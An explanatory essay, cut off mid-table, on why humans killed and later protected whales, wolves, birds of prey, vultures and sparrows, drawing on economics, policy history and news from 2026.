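In *Emptying the oceans*, Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) estimate that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Whalers usually hunted the most valuable species first and moved on to another when it became scarce.

Whalers started with the blue whale, the largest animal that has ever lived. They took almost 30,000 in the 1930–31 season alone, according to Sports Illustrated's *when a race breathes no more* (1970). The article gave estimates of 600 to 3,000 survivors forty years later. The industry relied on fin whales through the 1950s, then turned to the smaller sei whale. The table uses official catches from channel6.dk's *Whaling statistics*.

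| Season | Blue | Fin | Sei | Sperm | All large whales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | 372 | 19,182 | 13,690 | 29,255 | 63,001 |
| 1967–68 | 0 | 5,268 | 16,960 | 24,080 | 46,645 |
| 1977–78 | 0 | 650 | 634 | 10,274 | 12,720 |

The last total leaves out several thousand minke whales, a smaller species that the fleets began to hunt heavily as the larger ones ran out.

### Why an industry would destroy its own stock

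*Whales and threatened fishing cultures*, from the American think tank FREE, points out that a whale became property only once a whaler had harpooned and landed it. If ten equal fleets hunted the same stock, a fleet that spared a pregnant female could expect to catch only about a tenth of the young she added. It would give up the whole whale, while its rivals would get most of the benefit. Under these conditions, which economists call open access, fleets keep hunting until the catch barely covers their costs, and by then few animals may be left.

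A single owner would not necessarily solve the problem. The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that even an owner with no rivals, which would keep all the benefit of waiting, might earn most by wiping out its stock.

Suppose a company owns 10,000 whales, makes $1,000 profit on each one it catches, and can invest money at 7%. The whale population can't grow faster than 4% a year.

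- If the company catches only the yearly growth, it takes 400 whales and earns $400,000 a year for ever.
- If it catches all 10,000 at once and invests the $10 million, it earns $700,000 a year for ever.

The same reasoning applies to each whale, since whales left in the sea multiply by 4% a year while the money from selling them would grow by 7%. Waiting would pay only if the company expected its profit per whale to rise by about 3% a year. Cheap vegetable oils made that unlikely.

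The result also requires that catching the last animals is still profitable. Suppose a whale sells for $1,500 and costs $500 to catch when whales are common, but more than $1,500 once fewer than 1,000 are left. The company would then stop hunting at 1,000 or earlier, because each whale it leaves makes the next one cheaper to find.

Rarity protected blue whales less than one might expect, because a ship already in the Antarctic to hunt fin whales could shoot any blue whale it met at almost no extra cost. The biologist Trevor Branch and his colleagues have argued that such opportunistic hunting can push a rare species toward extinction long after hunting it alone has become unprofitable.

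Other economists have found limits to Clark's result. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when profit doesn't rise in proportion to the catch, extinction is the best plan only if the stock starts small. Sinn (1982) showed that extinction was no longer optimal in a similar model once he changed the assumptions about how harvesting works. Clark's result does have some historical support. Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, concluded that, under the usual assumptions of fisheries models, a regulator interested only in profit would have preserved the Arctic bowhead whales that Dutch crews hunted centuries ago, but that those assumptions were implausible for this hunt.

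Some whale populations grow faster than 4% a year. Since the hunting stopped, humpbacks off eastern Australia have increased by about 10% a year and Antarctic blue whales by perhaps 7%, though the blue whale estimate has wide margins of error. An owner who could earn 7% elsewhere would have had good reason to let the humpbacks recover. For humpbacks at least, open access probably explains more of the destruction than Clark's arithmetic does.

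### Quotas that failed

Whaling countries tried to restrain one another. In 1946 they agreed to set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based roughly on how much oil each species yielded.

The unit limited the amount of oil but not which species it came from. A fleet could use its units on the rarest whales, and had reason to, since killing one blue whale took less time than killing two fins. At first all the fleets shared one quota, and the season closed when they had filled it. Each company therefore bought more and faster boats to catch a larger share, and then needed large catches to pay for them.

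In the early 1960s a panel of scientists told the IWC that the fleets were killing far more whales than the stocks could replace. The commission protected Antarctic humpbacks in 1963 and blue whales soon afterward, when hardly any were left to catch. It kept the blue whale unit until 1972. Any member could exempt itself from a decision by filing an objection.

The Soviet Union lied to the IWC about how many whales it killed. Rocha and colleagues estimate that it caught 534,204 in total and hid 178,811 of them. In the Southern Hemisphere it killed more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported 2,710. It also killed hundreds of North Pacific right whales, an extremely rare species, and reported 11. According to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*, Soviet biologists commonly kept two sets of records.

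Soviet planners rewarded crews for meeting production targets and tended to raise those targets after a good year. As with East Germany's pig complex, a government without private competitors at home could treat animals as harshly as any company. Because the IWC had no international observers until 1972, honest fleets could not know that their restraint was partly pointless.

### How the 1982 vote was won

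In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. A few weeks later the United States proposed the halt to the IWC, but only four members voted for it, short of the required three-quarters of votes cast for or against.

Opponents of whaling then helped persuade more countries to join the IWC, which was open to any country, whether or not it had ever hunted whales. Membership more than doubled in ten years. In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Excluding abstentions, 78% voted in favour, just above the three-quarters required, so the proposal would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

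The vote alone didn't end whaling, because Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections that freed them from the ban. But American law let the government cut fishing rights in American waters for countries that undermined the IWC. Japan earned much more from fishing there than from whaling, and it withdrew its objection and stopped commercial whaling in 1988. It kept killing whales in the Antarctic under an exemption for science until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the program did not qualify for it.

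### Profit or sympathy

*Did regulation save the whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2005) suggests that economics did more than the moratorium to save them. The timing strongly supports this, as official catches of large whales fell by 80% between 1963–64 and 1977–78, years before the moratorium vote. Britain sent its last fleet to the Antarctic in the early 1960s and Norway in 1967–68, because too few whales remained to pay for the voyage. Margarine and soap makers could use vegetable oils instead of whale oil. By 1969–70, Japan and the Soviet Union were taking 84% of the reported catch.

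Public feeling changed mostly after this early decline, so it can't explain it. In 1970 the biologist Roger Payne released *Songs of the Humpback Whale*, an album of underwater recordings that sold more than 100,000 copies. Many listeners thought the songs sounded almost like music, and the songs became part of the campaign against whaling. In 1975 Greenpeace activists steered small boats between Soviet harpoon guns and sperm whales off California, and television stations showed the footage.

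But sympathy and concern about extinction also helped reduce the profits. In late 1970 the United States put eight species of large whale on its endangered list and closed its market to their products. The ban forced American manufacturers that used sperm whale oil as a fine lubricant to look for replacements, so the substitutes for sperm oil came partly after the whales were protected.

The history of lamp oil also shows that a substitute is not enough to protect whales. Kerosene replaced much of the whale oil in nineteenth-century lamps, and the fall in demand helped whales for a time (GeoGarage, 2024). In the twentieth century, better ships made whale products much cheaper, and demand rose higher than before. Without a legal ban, demand could have recovered again.

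The two causes worked together in Australia, where financial pressure ended whaling and public opinion made it hard to start again. The country's last whaling station hunted sperm whales from Albany, on the southwest coast. After protests, the government set up an inquiry in 1978 into whether whaling should continue. The company closed the station that November, before the inquiry had reported, blaming the falling market for sperm oil. The inquiry then recommended a permanent ban, and Australia became one of the strongest opponents of whaling in the IWC.

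The voting in 1982 fits this pattern. All seven countries that voted against the ban still had whaling industries, while almost none of the 25 that voted for it did. Most countries had nothing to lose by giving up whaling because it was no longer profitable. But falling profits can't explain why these countries voted for a ban at all, particularly one that covered minke whales, which still numbered in the hundreds of thousands and which Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union wanted to keep hunting.

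The countries that went on whaling are the best evidence that poor profits alone don't lead to protection. Whaling barely pays in Norway, Japan or Iceland, but all three governments have kept it legal. They have treated the right to hunt as a matter of tradition and national independence, and foreign campaigns may have hardened that attitude. Sympathy for whales has also been weaker there than in countries such as Australia. Lost profit therefore accounts for much of the fall in killing, and public sympathy for most of the legal protection that followed. If the public had sympathized with whales in 1930, when the industry was far richer, campaigns for protection might well have failed.

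### Whales and whaling in 2026

The moratorium did let many populations recover. The worldwide estimates below are several years old and have wide margins of error.

| Species | Killed 1900–1999 | Estimated number alive |
|---|---|---|
| Sperm | 761,523 | about 845,000 |
| Fin | 874,068 | about 100,000 adults |
| Humpback | more than 200,000 | about 135,000 |
| Blue | about 379,000 | 10,000 to 25,000 |

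Humpbacks have recovered best. The Queenslander's *'Not all good news' amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reports that some 50,000 migrate each year to Antarctic feeding grounds. In the western South Atlantic, humpbacks fell to around 450 in the 1950s and recovered to about 25,000 by 2019. Blue whales have recovered much less. Branch and his colleagues estimated that the Antarctic had about 239,000 before whaling, 360 in 1973 and 2,280 in 1998. The IWC's *total catches* lists no blue whales killed by whalers between the start of the moratorium and 2022.

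Banning whaling isn't always enough to protect whales. Only about 380 North Atlantic right whales remain, mainly because ships hit them and fishing ropes entangle them. Humpbacks in the North Pacific fell by about a fifth between 2012 and 2021, after a marine heat wave reduced their food.

Three countries still hunt large whales commercially:

- **Norway** killed 418 minke whales in 2026 out of a quota of 1,641, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Walfang in Europa* (2026). It never withdrew its objection to the moratorium.
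- **Japan** left the IWC in 2019 and now hunts only in its own waters. Japan Today's *Japan lands 1st catch of year as whaling season begins off Hokkaido* gives a 2026 quota of 145 minke whales, after a catch of 88 in 2025. Japan also runs a factory ship, which took 70 whales, including Bryde's and fin whales, on one recent voyage, according to the broadcaster KBC.
- **Iceland** killed 93 fin whales in 2026, as Iceland Review's *Iceland’s Whaling Season Ends After 93 Fin Whales* (2026) reports, although scientists had advised a limit of 150.

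Iceland may be the next country to stop whaling. Its whalers caught nothing in 2024 or 2025, partly because weak demand made the hunt unprofitable, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in February 2027 that could end whaling, and Arab News' *Iceland looks to end whale hunting* reports that the industry minister said the hunt was barely profitable and animal protection was a priority. A poll in iDNES.cz's *Ochrana zvířat nebo tradice?* found that 40% of Icelanders did not support whaling, a third did and 26% were neutral.

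The IWC has kept the ban. At its meeting in Hobart, Australia, which ended on October 2, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a path back to commercial whaling, but Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day, as Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. The three-quarters rule that made the ban hard to pass now makes it hard to lift. The rule also blocked a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, which fell four votes short at the same meeting, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

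The moratorium is also limited to large whales. The same article cites Greenpeace's estimate that hunters kill more than 100,000 dolphins and small whales a year.

Whales were very useful to people until whaling fleets had killed most of them and other oils had replaced whale oil. No single fleet had reason to hold back, because its competitors would kill the whales it spared. Public sympathy for whales and the campaigns to protect them became powerful around 1970, when most countries already had little to lose by restricting whaling. The campaigners then won a ban that stayed in place after whales were no longer scarce, and whaling nearly ended.

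## Wolves and birds of prey, from bounties to protection and partly back

Unlike whalers, who sold what they killed, farmers and governments killed wolves mainly to be rid of them. A dead wolf was worth little beyond its skin, so governments paid a bounty, a cash reward for each animal killed. The Massachusetts Bay Colony introduced one in 1630. In 1915 Congress began paying federal hunters to kill wolves on public land. The hunters set traps, put out poisoned meat and dug pups out of dens. Even in Yellowstone National Park, government staff and hunters killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926.

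At least a quarter of a million wolves probably lived in the United States before European settlement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump again seeks to remove protections for wolves*. By the 1950s the lower 48 states (all except Alaska and Hawaii) had fewer than a thousand, nearly all in northern Minnesota. A campaign led by ranchers had wiped out wolves in the Pacific Northwest by then, according to KLCC's *Trump's removal of wolf protections would change little in the Pacific Northwest* (2026). Wisconsin kept paying its wolf bounty until 1957, when hardly any wolves were left in the state.

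European governments did the same over a longer period. England had no wolves by about 1500 and Ireland had none after 1786. France raised its bounties in 1882 and had lost almost all its wolves by the 1930s. Sweden paid for dead wolves until 1965 and protected the species the next year, when only a handful remained. Larger numbers survived in Eastern Europe, Spain and the mountains of Italy.

### How wolves came back

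The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to kill or harm animals that the government lists as endangered, and it lets almost anyone sue the government for failing to apply it. Only four members of the House voted against the final bill. Wolves gained protection in 1974 and began to spread from Minnesota into Wisconsin and Michigan on their own.

Federal biologists reintroduced wolves from Canada in 1995 and 1996, releasing 31 in Yellowstone and 35 in central Idaho over the objections of many ranchers. To make the plan more acceptable, the government classed the animals as an "experimental" population, which meant that a rancher could legally shoot one caught attacking livestock. A private group also paid ranchers for livestock that wolves killed. The economist John Duffield and his colleagues estimated that visitors who came because of the wolves spent about $35 million a year in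 the area.

The lower 48 states now have about 7,600 wolves, roughly 3% of the estimated number before settlement. More than 4,000 live around the Great Lakes, according to KBIA's *Trump plan would allow ranchers to kill wolves* (2026). The government's recovery target there was 100 wolves in Michigan and Wisconsin combined, as long as Minnesota's population stayed stable or grew. Those two states now have over 1,900.

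### Twenty years of delisting and lawsuits

Since the 2000s the federal government has repeatedly tried to "delist" wolves, which means to take them off the endangered list and leave their management to the states. The table lists the main attempts.

| Federal decision | Wolves delisted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Great Lakes | A judge restored protection in 2008 |
| 2009 | Most of the Northern Rockies | A judge restored protection in 2010, and Congress removed it in 2011 |
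| 2011 | Great Lakes | A judge restored protection in 2014 |
| 2020 | Nearly all the rest of the lower 48 | A judge restored protection in 2022 |

Administrations of both parties supported delisting wolves. The Obama administration made the second attempt to delist them in the Great Lakes, and the Biden administration defended Trump's 2020 delisting decision in court. The judges mostly objected to how the Fish and Wildlife Service reached its decisions. In 2022, according to NRDC, an environmental group and one of the plaintiffs, the court found that the agency had not properly considered what counts as a "significant" part of the wolf's range, or why wolves had disappeared from so much of it.

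Congress attached its 2011 delisting of wolves to a spending bill and barred courts from reviewing it. Montana and Idaho soon opened hunting seasons. A group partly funded by Idaho now reimburses hunters and trappers for their expenses, sometimes more than $1,000 a wolf, which is close to a bounty. Around the Great Lakes, people killed an estimated 1,500 wolves in the three years before the 2014 ruling, according to a campaign group's statement on Common Dreams (2020). In Wisconsin's February 2021 hunt, hunters killed 218 wolves in less than three days, though the quota was 119. The state has since changed its rules to prevent a repeat.

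But wolf populations have not collapsed where hunting is legal. Safari Club International (2026), a hunting group, claims that populations in the Northern Rockies have been stable or growing for 15 years. Official estimates for Idaho and Montana have in fact fallen from their peaks, but recent ones are still around a thousand wolves or more in each state, compared with a federal minimum of 150.

In December 2025 the House passed a bill to delist wolves, which would end their federal protection. Stevenson (2026), in *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf*, reports that Senator Cory Booker blocked an attempt to pass the Senate version the following August. A rival bill from two Democrats would delist only the Great Lakes wolves, and only after the government had updated its plan for monitoring them (PJ Media, 2026, *Trump Put Wolf Protections on the Clock. What Would Change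 in Wisconsin?*). On September 4, 2026, President Trump gave his interior secretary until December 3 to determine whether wolves qualify for delisting.

On October 13 a federal appeals court heard arguments over the 2020 delisting and a separate case about the Northern Rockies, in which a judge in Montana had ordered the agency to reconsider its refusal to protect wolves there again. Lingenfelter (2026) reports in *At Ninth Circuit, a Fight Over What 'Recovered' Means for Montana's Wolves* that the government's lawyer argued that a species can't be in danger of extinction in a place where it doesn't live. The lawyer added that the old losses no longer matter because "we are no longer actively trying to exterminate the wolves". One judge wondered whether land without wolves might itself be evidence of decline.

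The government and the conservation groups define recovery differently. The government considers a species recovered once it is unlikely to die out, and wolves probably meet that standard. The conservation groups also want wolves back in other suitable parts of their old range, and a lawyer for the groups told the court that wolves limited to a couple of regions have not recovered, according to Lundquist's *Appeals Court hears wolf ESA cases in Missoula*. Wolves are far from meeting this second standard, and hunting groups ask how any species that has lost its land to cities and farms could ever meet it.

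### How much damage wolves do

Wolves kill a small share of farm animals. Minnesota, which has about two million cattle, confirmed 102 wolf attacks on livestock and pets last year, and Michigan had confirmed three by October 2026. Brian Roell, Michigan's large carnivore specialist, told KBIA that delisting would not save the beef industry. Bolster and Aldhous (2026) found in *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* that ranchers support delisting but were losing more income to cheaper foreign beef than to wolves. Trump had let that beef in by lifting tariffs.

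These totals don't show how unevenly the losses fall, since one pack can attack the same few farms repeatedly. In California, a single pack was involved in 70 attacks on livestock between March and September 2025, and the state decided to kill four of the pack's wolves, according to Peterson's *Feds scrap nationwide wolf recovery plan*. The official counts are also too low, because a pack can eat an entire calf and leave nothing for an inspector to find.

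Researchers disagree about whether killing wolves protects livestock. Adrian Treves of the University of Wisconsin told KBIA that after wolves were killed on one farm, neighboring farms lost more animals, and that non-lethal methods work better. A Michigan farmer in the same article lost several animals until he put up an electric fence. But Elizabeth Bradley and her colleagues found in a 2015 study of attacks in Montana, Idaho and Wyoming that removing a whole pack cut later attacks in the area by about 79% over five years, while removing part of a pack helped much less. Killing an occasional wolf may therefore achieve little, while killing whole packs can work but reduces the wolf population.

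### Europe lowers its protection

European wolves recovered mostly by spreading on their own. They crossed from Italy into France in the early 1990s and from Poland into eastern Germany around 2000. A 1992 European law gave most of them "strict protection", which meant a country could allow a wolf to be shot only as an exception, when nothing else would solve the problem. By 2023 the European Union had about 20,000 wolves.

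In December 2023 the European Commission proposed lowering the wolf's status to "protected", which lets governments allow hunting as long as the population stays healthy. A wolf had killed a pony belonging to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, the year before, and critics accused her of acting out of personal interest. The Commission's own review had found that wolves killed about 0.065% of the EU's sheep each year. In *The downgrading of wolf protection in the European Union*, Saz-Carranza and Serrano i Sorroca criticize the consultation as rushed and argue that the evidence supported a different conclusion.

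The EU first had to persuade the members of the Bern Convention, a wider European treaty on wildlife, to weaken wolf protection, and they agreed in December 2024. The European Parliament approved the change to EU law in May 2025, and it took effect that July. Mongabay's *EU's legislative body accepts weakening of wolf protection* (2025) reports that hunters and landowners welcomed Parliament's vote and environmental groups were dismayed.

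Governments have begun to use their new freedom. Germany added wolves to its hunting law in April 2026. On November 23 the Dutch government announced plans to let provinces shoot wolves and set up wolf-free zones, according to IamExpat's *The Netherlands plans to allow wolf culling and wolf-free zones* (2026). The country had only about 14 packs in 2025, but it had 1,114 confirmed reports of damage to livestock and two confirmed cases of wolves injuring people. Wageningen University had estimated that the Netherlands should support 23 to 56 packs. The Italian biologist Marco Apollonio counted Dutch wolves as part of a larger Central European population and reached an answer that suited the government better.

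The weaker status still has some legal force. Johansson (2026), in *EU upprepar kritik mot Sveriges vargpolitik*, reports that the Commission has again criticized Sweden for setting its reference level for wolves, now 220, too low. The underlying law may also change. According to *Weber's EPP continues its crusade against nature, with the far right's help* (2026), a campaign statement by the European Environmental Bureau, the European Parliament backed an amendment on November 25 that would require the Commission to revise the EU's main nature laws in 2027. National governments would still have to agree.

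### Eagles, hawks and DDT

Governments paid bounties on birds of prey as well. The bald eagle had been on the US national seal since 1782, but Alaska introduced a bounty on it in 1917 because salmon fishermen and fox farmers saw eagles as competitors and thieves. By the time the bounty ended in the early 1950s, people had claimed it for more than 100,000 eagles.

Pennsylvania paid a $5 bounty for each dead goshawk. Every autumn, hunters gathered on a ridge where migrating hawks pass close to the ground and shot them by the hundred, including species with no bounty. Photographs of the dead birds reached Rosalie Edge, a New York campaigner and former suffragist. In 1934 she leased the ridge, called Hawk Mountain, and hired a warden, Maurice Broun, to keep the hunters out. It became the world's first refuge for birds of prey. Broun also counted the hawks and eagles as they flew past.

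In 1940 Congress made it a crime to kill bald eagles. It called the bird a symbol of American freedom, but exempted Alaska, where eagles were still common and the bounty continued. The law also left out golden eagles, which ranchers shot because they sometimes take lambs. Congress added golden eagles in 1962, partly because young bald eagles look so much like them that hunters were shooting both.

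By then the pesticide DDT was doing more harm than guns. Farmers and towns had sprayed it widely since the 1940s. It washed into rivers, built up in fish and reached high concentrations in the birds that ate them. One of its breakdown products reduces the calcium in eggshells, so the eggs cracked under the parents. Broun's counts at Hawk Mountain gave an early sign of the problem. Young birds made up about 40% of the bald eagles passing in the late 1930s, but only about 20% in the late 1950s. Rachel Carson used these figures in *Silent Spring* (1962), her book against the careless use of pesticides. In 1963 the lower 48 states had 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles.

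The Environmental Protection Agency banned nearly all uses of DDT in 1972. The number of nesting pairs of bald eagles reached 9,789 by 2007, when the government delisted the species. A federal survey estimated that the lower 48 states had about 316,700 eagles in 2018–19. The ban probably contributed most to this recovery, since eagles had kept declining for three decades after the 1940 law, but protection from shooting and the release of young birds also helped.

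### Hen harriers on British grouse moors

Britain has protected most of its birds of prey since 1954, but people still secretly kill them where they interfere with shooting. On a driven grouse moor, a line of people walks through the heather to drive red grouse toward the guns, and clients pay well to shoot large numbers of birds. The hen harrier, a hawk that nests on the same moors, eats grouse chicks. When harriers lived undisturbed at Langholm in southern Scotland in the 1990s, scientists estimated that birds of prey halved the number of grouse in autumn. The owner stopped driven shooting there.

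In 2019, Megan Murgatroyd and her colleagues published a study of 58 young harriers wearing satellite tags. They concluded that people had killed, or very probably killed, 72% of them. A harrier was ten times as likely to die or disappear in an area that was mostly grouse moor as in an area with none. A tag that suddenly stops transmitting is indirect evidence of a killing, but tags rarely fail this way, and faults would not cluster on grouse moors.

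The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds counted 102 hen harriers killed, or suspected killed, across the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2024, most of them on or near grouse moors. Scientists think England alone has room for about 300 pairs, but it had 54 nests in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The 2023 count came during a trial in which the government let moor owners have harrier chicks taken away, raised in captivity and released elsewhere. This made harriers easier to tolerate, but the killing continued and the government ended the scheme in 2025.

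People who kill birds of prey are very hard to catch, because a gamekeeper works alone on private land and can bury the bird. Since 2024, Scotland has required grouse moors to have a license, which the authorities can suspend on a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction needs.

### India's vultures

Tens of millions of vultures lived in India in the 1980s. They had no bounty on them and needed no protection from farmers, and they ate the carcasses of cattle that most Hindus would not eat. During the 1990s they began to die in enormous numbers, and by 2007 the most common species, the white-rumped vulture, had declined by 99.9%.

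For years nobody knew why the vultures were dying. In 2004 Lindsay Oaks and his colleagues, working in Pakistan, traced the deaths to diclofenac, a painkiller that farmers had begun giving to cattle after cheap versions came on sale in the 1990s. Vultures that ate a recently treated animal died of kidney failure within days, so farmers had been killing them by accident. India banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006, but vultures breed slowly and remain rare.

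The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan (2024) estimated how this affected people. They had no district counts of vultures, so they used maps of suitable habitat to separate the districts that probably had many vultures from those that had few. Death rates in the two groups moved together until the drug became cheap. Afterward they rose by more than 4% in the vulture districts compared with the others, or about 104,000 extra deaths a year from 2000 to 2005 and roughly half a million in all. Valuing each life at about $665,000, Frank and Sudarshan put the loss at $69 billion a year.

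They suggest two causes. Carcasses rotted in fields and rivers and polluted the water, and stray dogs multiplied on the meat and spread rabies. Rabies vaccine sales rose and water quality fell in the affected districts. Rabies can explain only part of the total, since the usual estimate for India at the time was about 20,000 rabies deaths a year from all sources. Most of the extra deaths would have to come from dirty water and other infections, which are harder to trace. The half-million figure is therefore uncertain, but the timing and location of the deaths make a large effect plausible. Vultures had been disposing of carcasses for free, and nobody had measured the value of this before the birds declined.

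### Why killing gave way to protection

Writers offer several explanations for why governments that had paid for dead wolves and eagles came to protect them.

**Rarity** as an explanation fits part of the record. Congress protected bald eagles in the lower 48, where they were scarce, and left them under a bounty in Alaska, where they were common. But wolves were nearly gone from most states by the 1930s, and the bounties on them continued for decades. Rarity mattered mainly because few people stood to lose money from protecting a rare animal. By 1973 almost no member of Congress represented ranchers who were losing livestock to wolves, which helps explain the lopsided vote for the Endangered Species Act. Whales gained protection in a similar way, once most countries had stopped earning money from them.

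**Ecological science** changed opinion among specialists first. The forester Aldo Leopold, who had shot wolves as a young man, described in a 1949 essay how deer multiplied without wolves and stripped the mountains bare. The Park Service had largely stopped killing predators in the 1930s, but the law did not change for another forty years. Claims that wolves restored Yellowstone's willows and streams came after the wolves' return in 1995, so they can't have caused it, and ecologists still argue about how much of that recovery was due to wolves. By contrast, research on DDT identified a cause that the government could remove, and the ban followed within a few years.

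**Urban voters** gained influence as fewer Americans lived on farms. In 2020, 50.9% of Colorado voters approved a measure requiring the state to bring wolves back. Most of the support came from Denver, Boulder and their suburbs, but the state released the wolves on the other side of the mountains. By September 2026, 13 of the 25 wolves brought in had died and the population was 32, according to Colorado Politics' *U.S. Rep. Lauren Boebert calls Trump's 90-day wolf-delisting review 'real progress'* (2026). The vote shows that city dwellers can impose wolves on ranchers, though it came long after the main change in policy.

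National symbolism probably explains why the bald eagle got its own law in 1940 and the golden eagle wasn't protected until 22 years later. It explains little else, because Alaska paid bounties on bald eagles when they were already a national emblem, and wolves gained protection even though they were more often seen as villains.

**Enforceable laws** came last, so they can't have started the change, but they did preserve it. Without the right to sue, conservation groups could not have undone the wolf delistings of 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2020. On the British moors, by contrast, harriers are protected by law but easy to kill when nobody can prove who did it.

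The order of events therefore suggests that several causes combined. Wolves and eagles became scarce enough that protecting them cost little, public sympathy for them grew in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Congress responded with a law that courts later applied when protection had become expensive.

### Protection for a common animal

The retreat from protection began when wolves again became numerous enough to trouble farmers, but numbers alone don't cause a retreat. Bald eagles are now about forty times as common as wolves in the lower 48, and there is no serious campaign to resume killing them, because they cause people very little loss and the 1940 law still protects each one. The Dutch government is planning wolf-free zones even though the country has only 14 packs. Wolves, unlike eagles, cause a small, organized group of people to lose money and sleep.

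Farmers notice when wolves kill a calf, but drivers can't tell when wolves have kept them from hitting a deer. Jennifer Raynor and her colleagues estimated in 2021 that wolves had reduced collisions between deer and cars in Wisconsin counties by about a quarter, mostly because deer avoid the roads and trails that wolves use. They valued the saving at 63 times the cost of confirmed attacks on livestock. The benefits of India's vultures were similarly hard to notice.

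Supporters of the retreat deny that it is a betrayal. Office of Rep. Tom Tiffany's *Tiffany Applauds White House's Action to Delist Gray Wolves* (2026) argues that the wolf has recovered, that rural families bear the damage, and that judges from other states should not decide. Many biologists agree that the endangered list is for emergencies and that animals should be able to come off it. Some also argue that farmers will tolerate wolves better if they can legally shoot a few. The farmer in KBIA's article who bought the fence says that local people are already killing wolves "in the back way". But Treves and Guillaume Chapron found in 2016 that wolf population growth in Wisconsin and Michigan slowed in periods when the government allowed culling, by more than the legal killing explained. They inferred that poaching had increased. Other researchers dispute their statistics, so it remains unclear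 whether legal hunting makes people more tolerant of wolves.

The retreat has also been partial. The old bounties aimed to eliminate wolves, whereas the new rules set minimum numbers and require governments to keep counting them. When the U.S. Department of the Interior (2020) delisted wolves, it promised to monitor them for five years. The weaker rules protect the population rather than each wolf, which is worse for the wolves that hunters shoot but still much better for the species than the policy of 1915.

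Wolves and birds of prey suffered mostly because they interfered with farming, fishing or shooting, and governments paid to eliminate them. They were useful, but in ways that were hard to see, and vultures declined through neglect although nobody wanted them gone. Wolves and eagles came back because people found them appealing and campaigned for them, once leaving them alone required little sacrifice. That is still true of eagles, but the returning wolf packs became a burden to some people, who have since won back part of the right to kill them.

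## Campaigns to wipe out rats, sparrows and screwworms

Governments could wipe out wolves with bounties and poison because wolves are large and breed slowly. Smaller animals are harder to remove, so pest managers distinguish control from eradication. Control means keeping numbers low enough to tolerate, and the work never ends. Eradication means removing every animal from an area, which costs much more at first but may leave little to do afterward except watch for new arrivals. Three of the four campaigns below aimed for eradication, while the American plan to shoot barred owls aims only for control.

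### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers complained to Mao Zedong, China's leader, that sparrows ate their grain. He put sparrows on a list of "four pests" with rats, flies and mosquitoes, which spread disease. Mao went ahead with the campaign even though the biologist Zhu Xi warned him that sparrows also eat the insects that attack crops. Zhu pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 and had to bring them back after insects multiplied.

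The campaign began in earnest in 1958. Sparrows were the easiest of the four pests to kill, so local officials concentrated on them. Crowds tore down nests, smashed eggs and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they fell from exhaustion. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

Insects make up to 70–80% of a young sparrow's diet. In 1959 insects swarmed over the countryside and stripped the leaves from city trees. That November the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, and the following spring he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though there is little firm evidence of this.

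By then China was in a famine that killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. To estimate how much the sparrow campaign contributed, Frank and colleagues compared counties with more and less suitable habitat for sparrows. Before 1958, harvests in the more suitable counties had not been falling relative to the others. Afterward, rice and wheat harvests fell further there, while sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better. Officials also took a larger share of the harvest from those counties, probably because they expected the campaign to have raised it.

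Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the lost crops and about 1.95 million deaths, 6.5% of the famine's total, to the killing of sparrows. There is fairly good evidence that the campaign made the famine worse, but the number of deaths is much less certain. The rise in deaths over 1958–61 is statistically significant when counties are split in half by suitability score, but not when each county's exact score is used. Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of sparrows would have killed so many people without the government's grain seizures.

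Sparrows became a target only because they ate grain. VoxDev, an economics website, describes the campaign's logic as not irrational on its face. Sparrows also ate insects, but that was harder to see.

### How sterile flies removed the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. The female lays her eggs in a wound, even one as small as a tick bite, and an untreated animal often dies. Before eradication, the fly cost ranchers in the American Southwest $50–100 million a year, according to the *New World Screwworm Ready Reference Guide* from APHIS, the USDA's animal health agency.

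Edward Knipling, a USDA entomologist, based his method on the fact that a female screwworm fly normally mates only once. Factories could breed flies, sterilize them with radiation and release them from aircraft. A wild female that mated with a sterile male would lay eggs that never hatched.

A simple model like Knipling's shows the advantage of releasing sterile males over spraying insecticide. Suppose an area has a million wild flies of each sex, and each fertile mating produces five daughters that live to breed. One program releases nine million sterile males each generation, and another sprays an insecticide that kills 90% of the flies each generation.

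| Generation | Wild females, with sterile males | Wild females, with insecticide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 131,579 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 9,480 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 62,500 |
| 6 | 0 | 31,250 |

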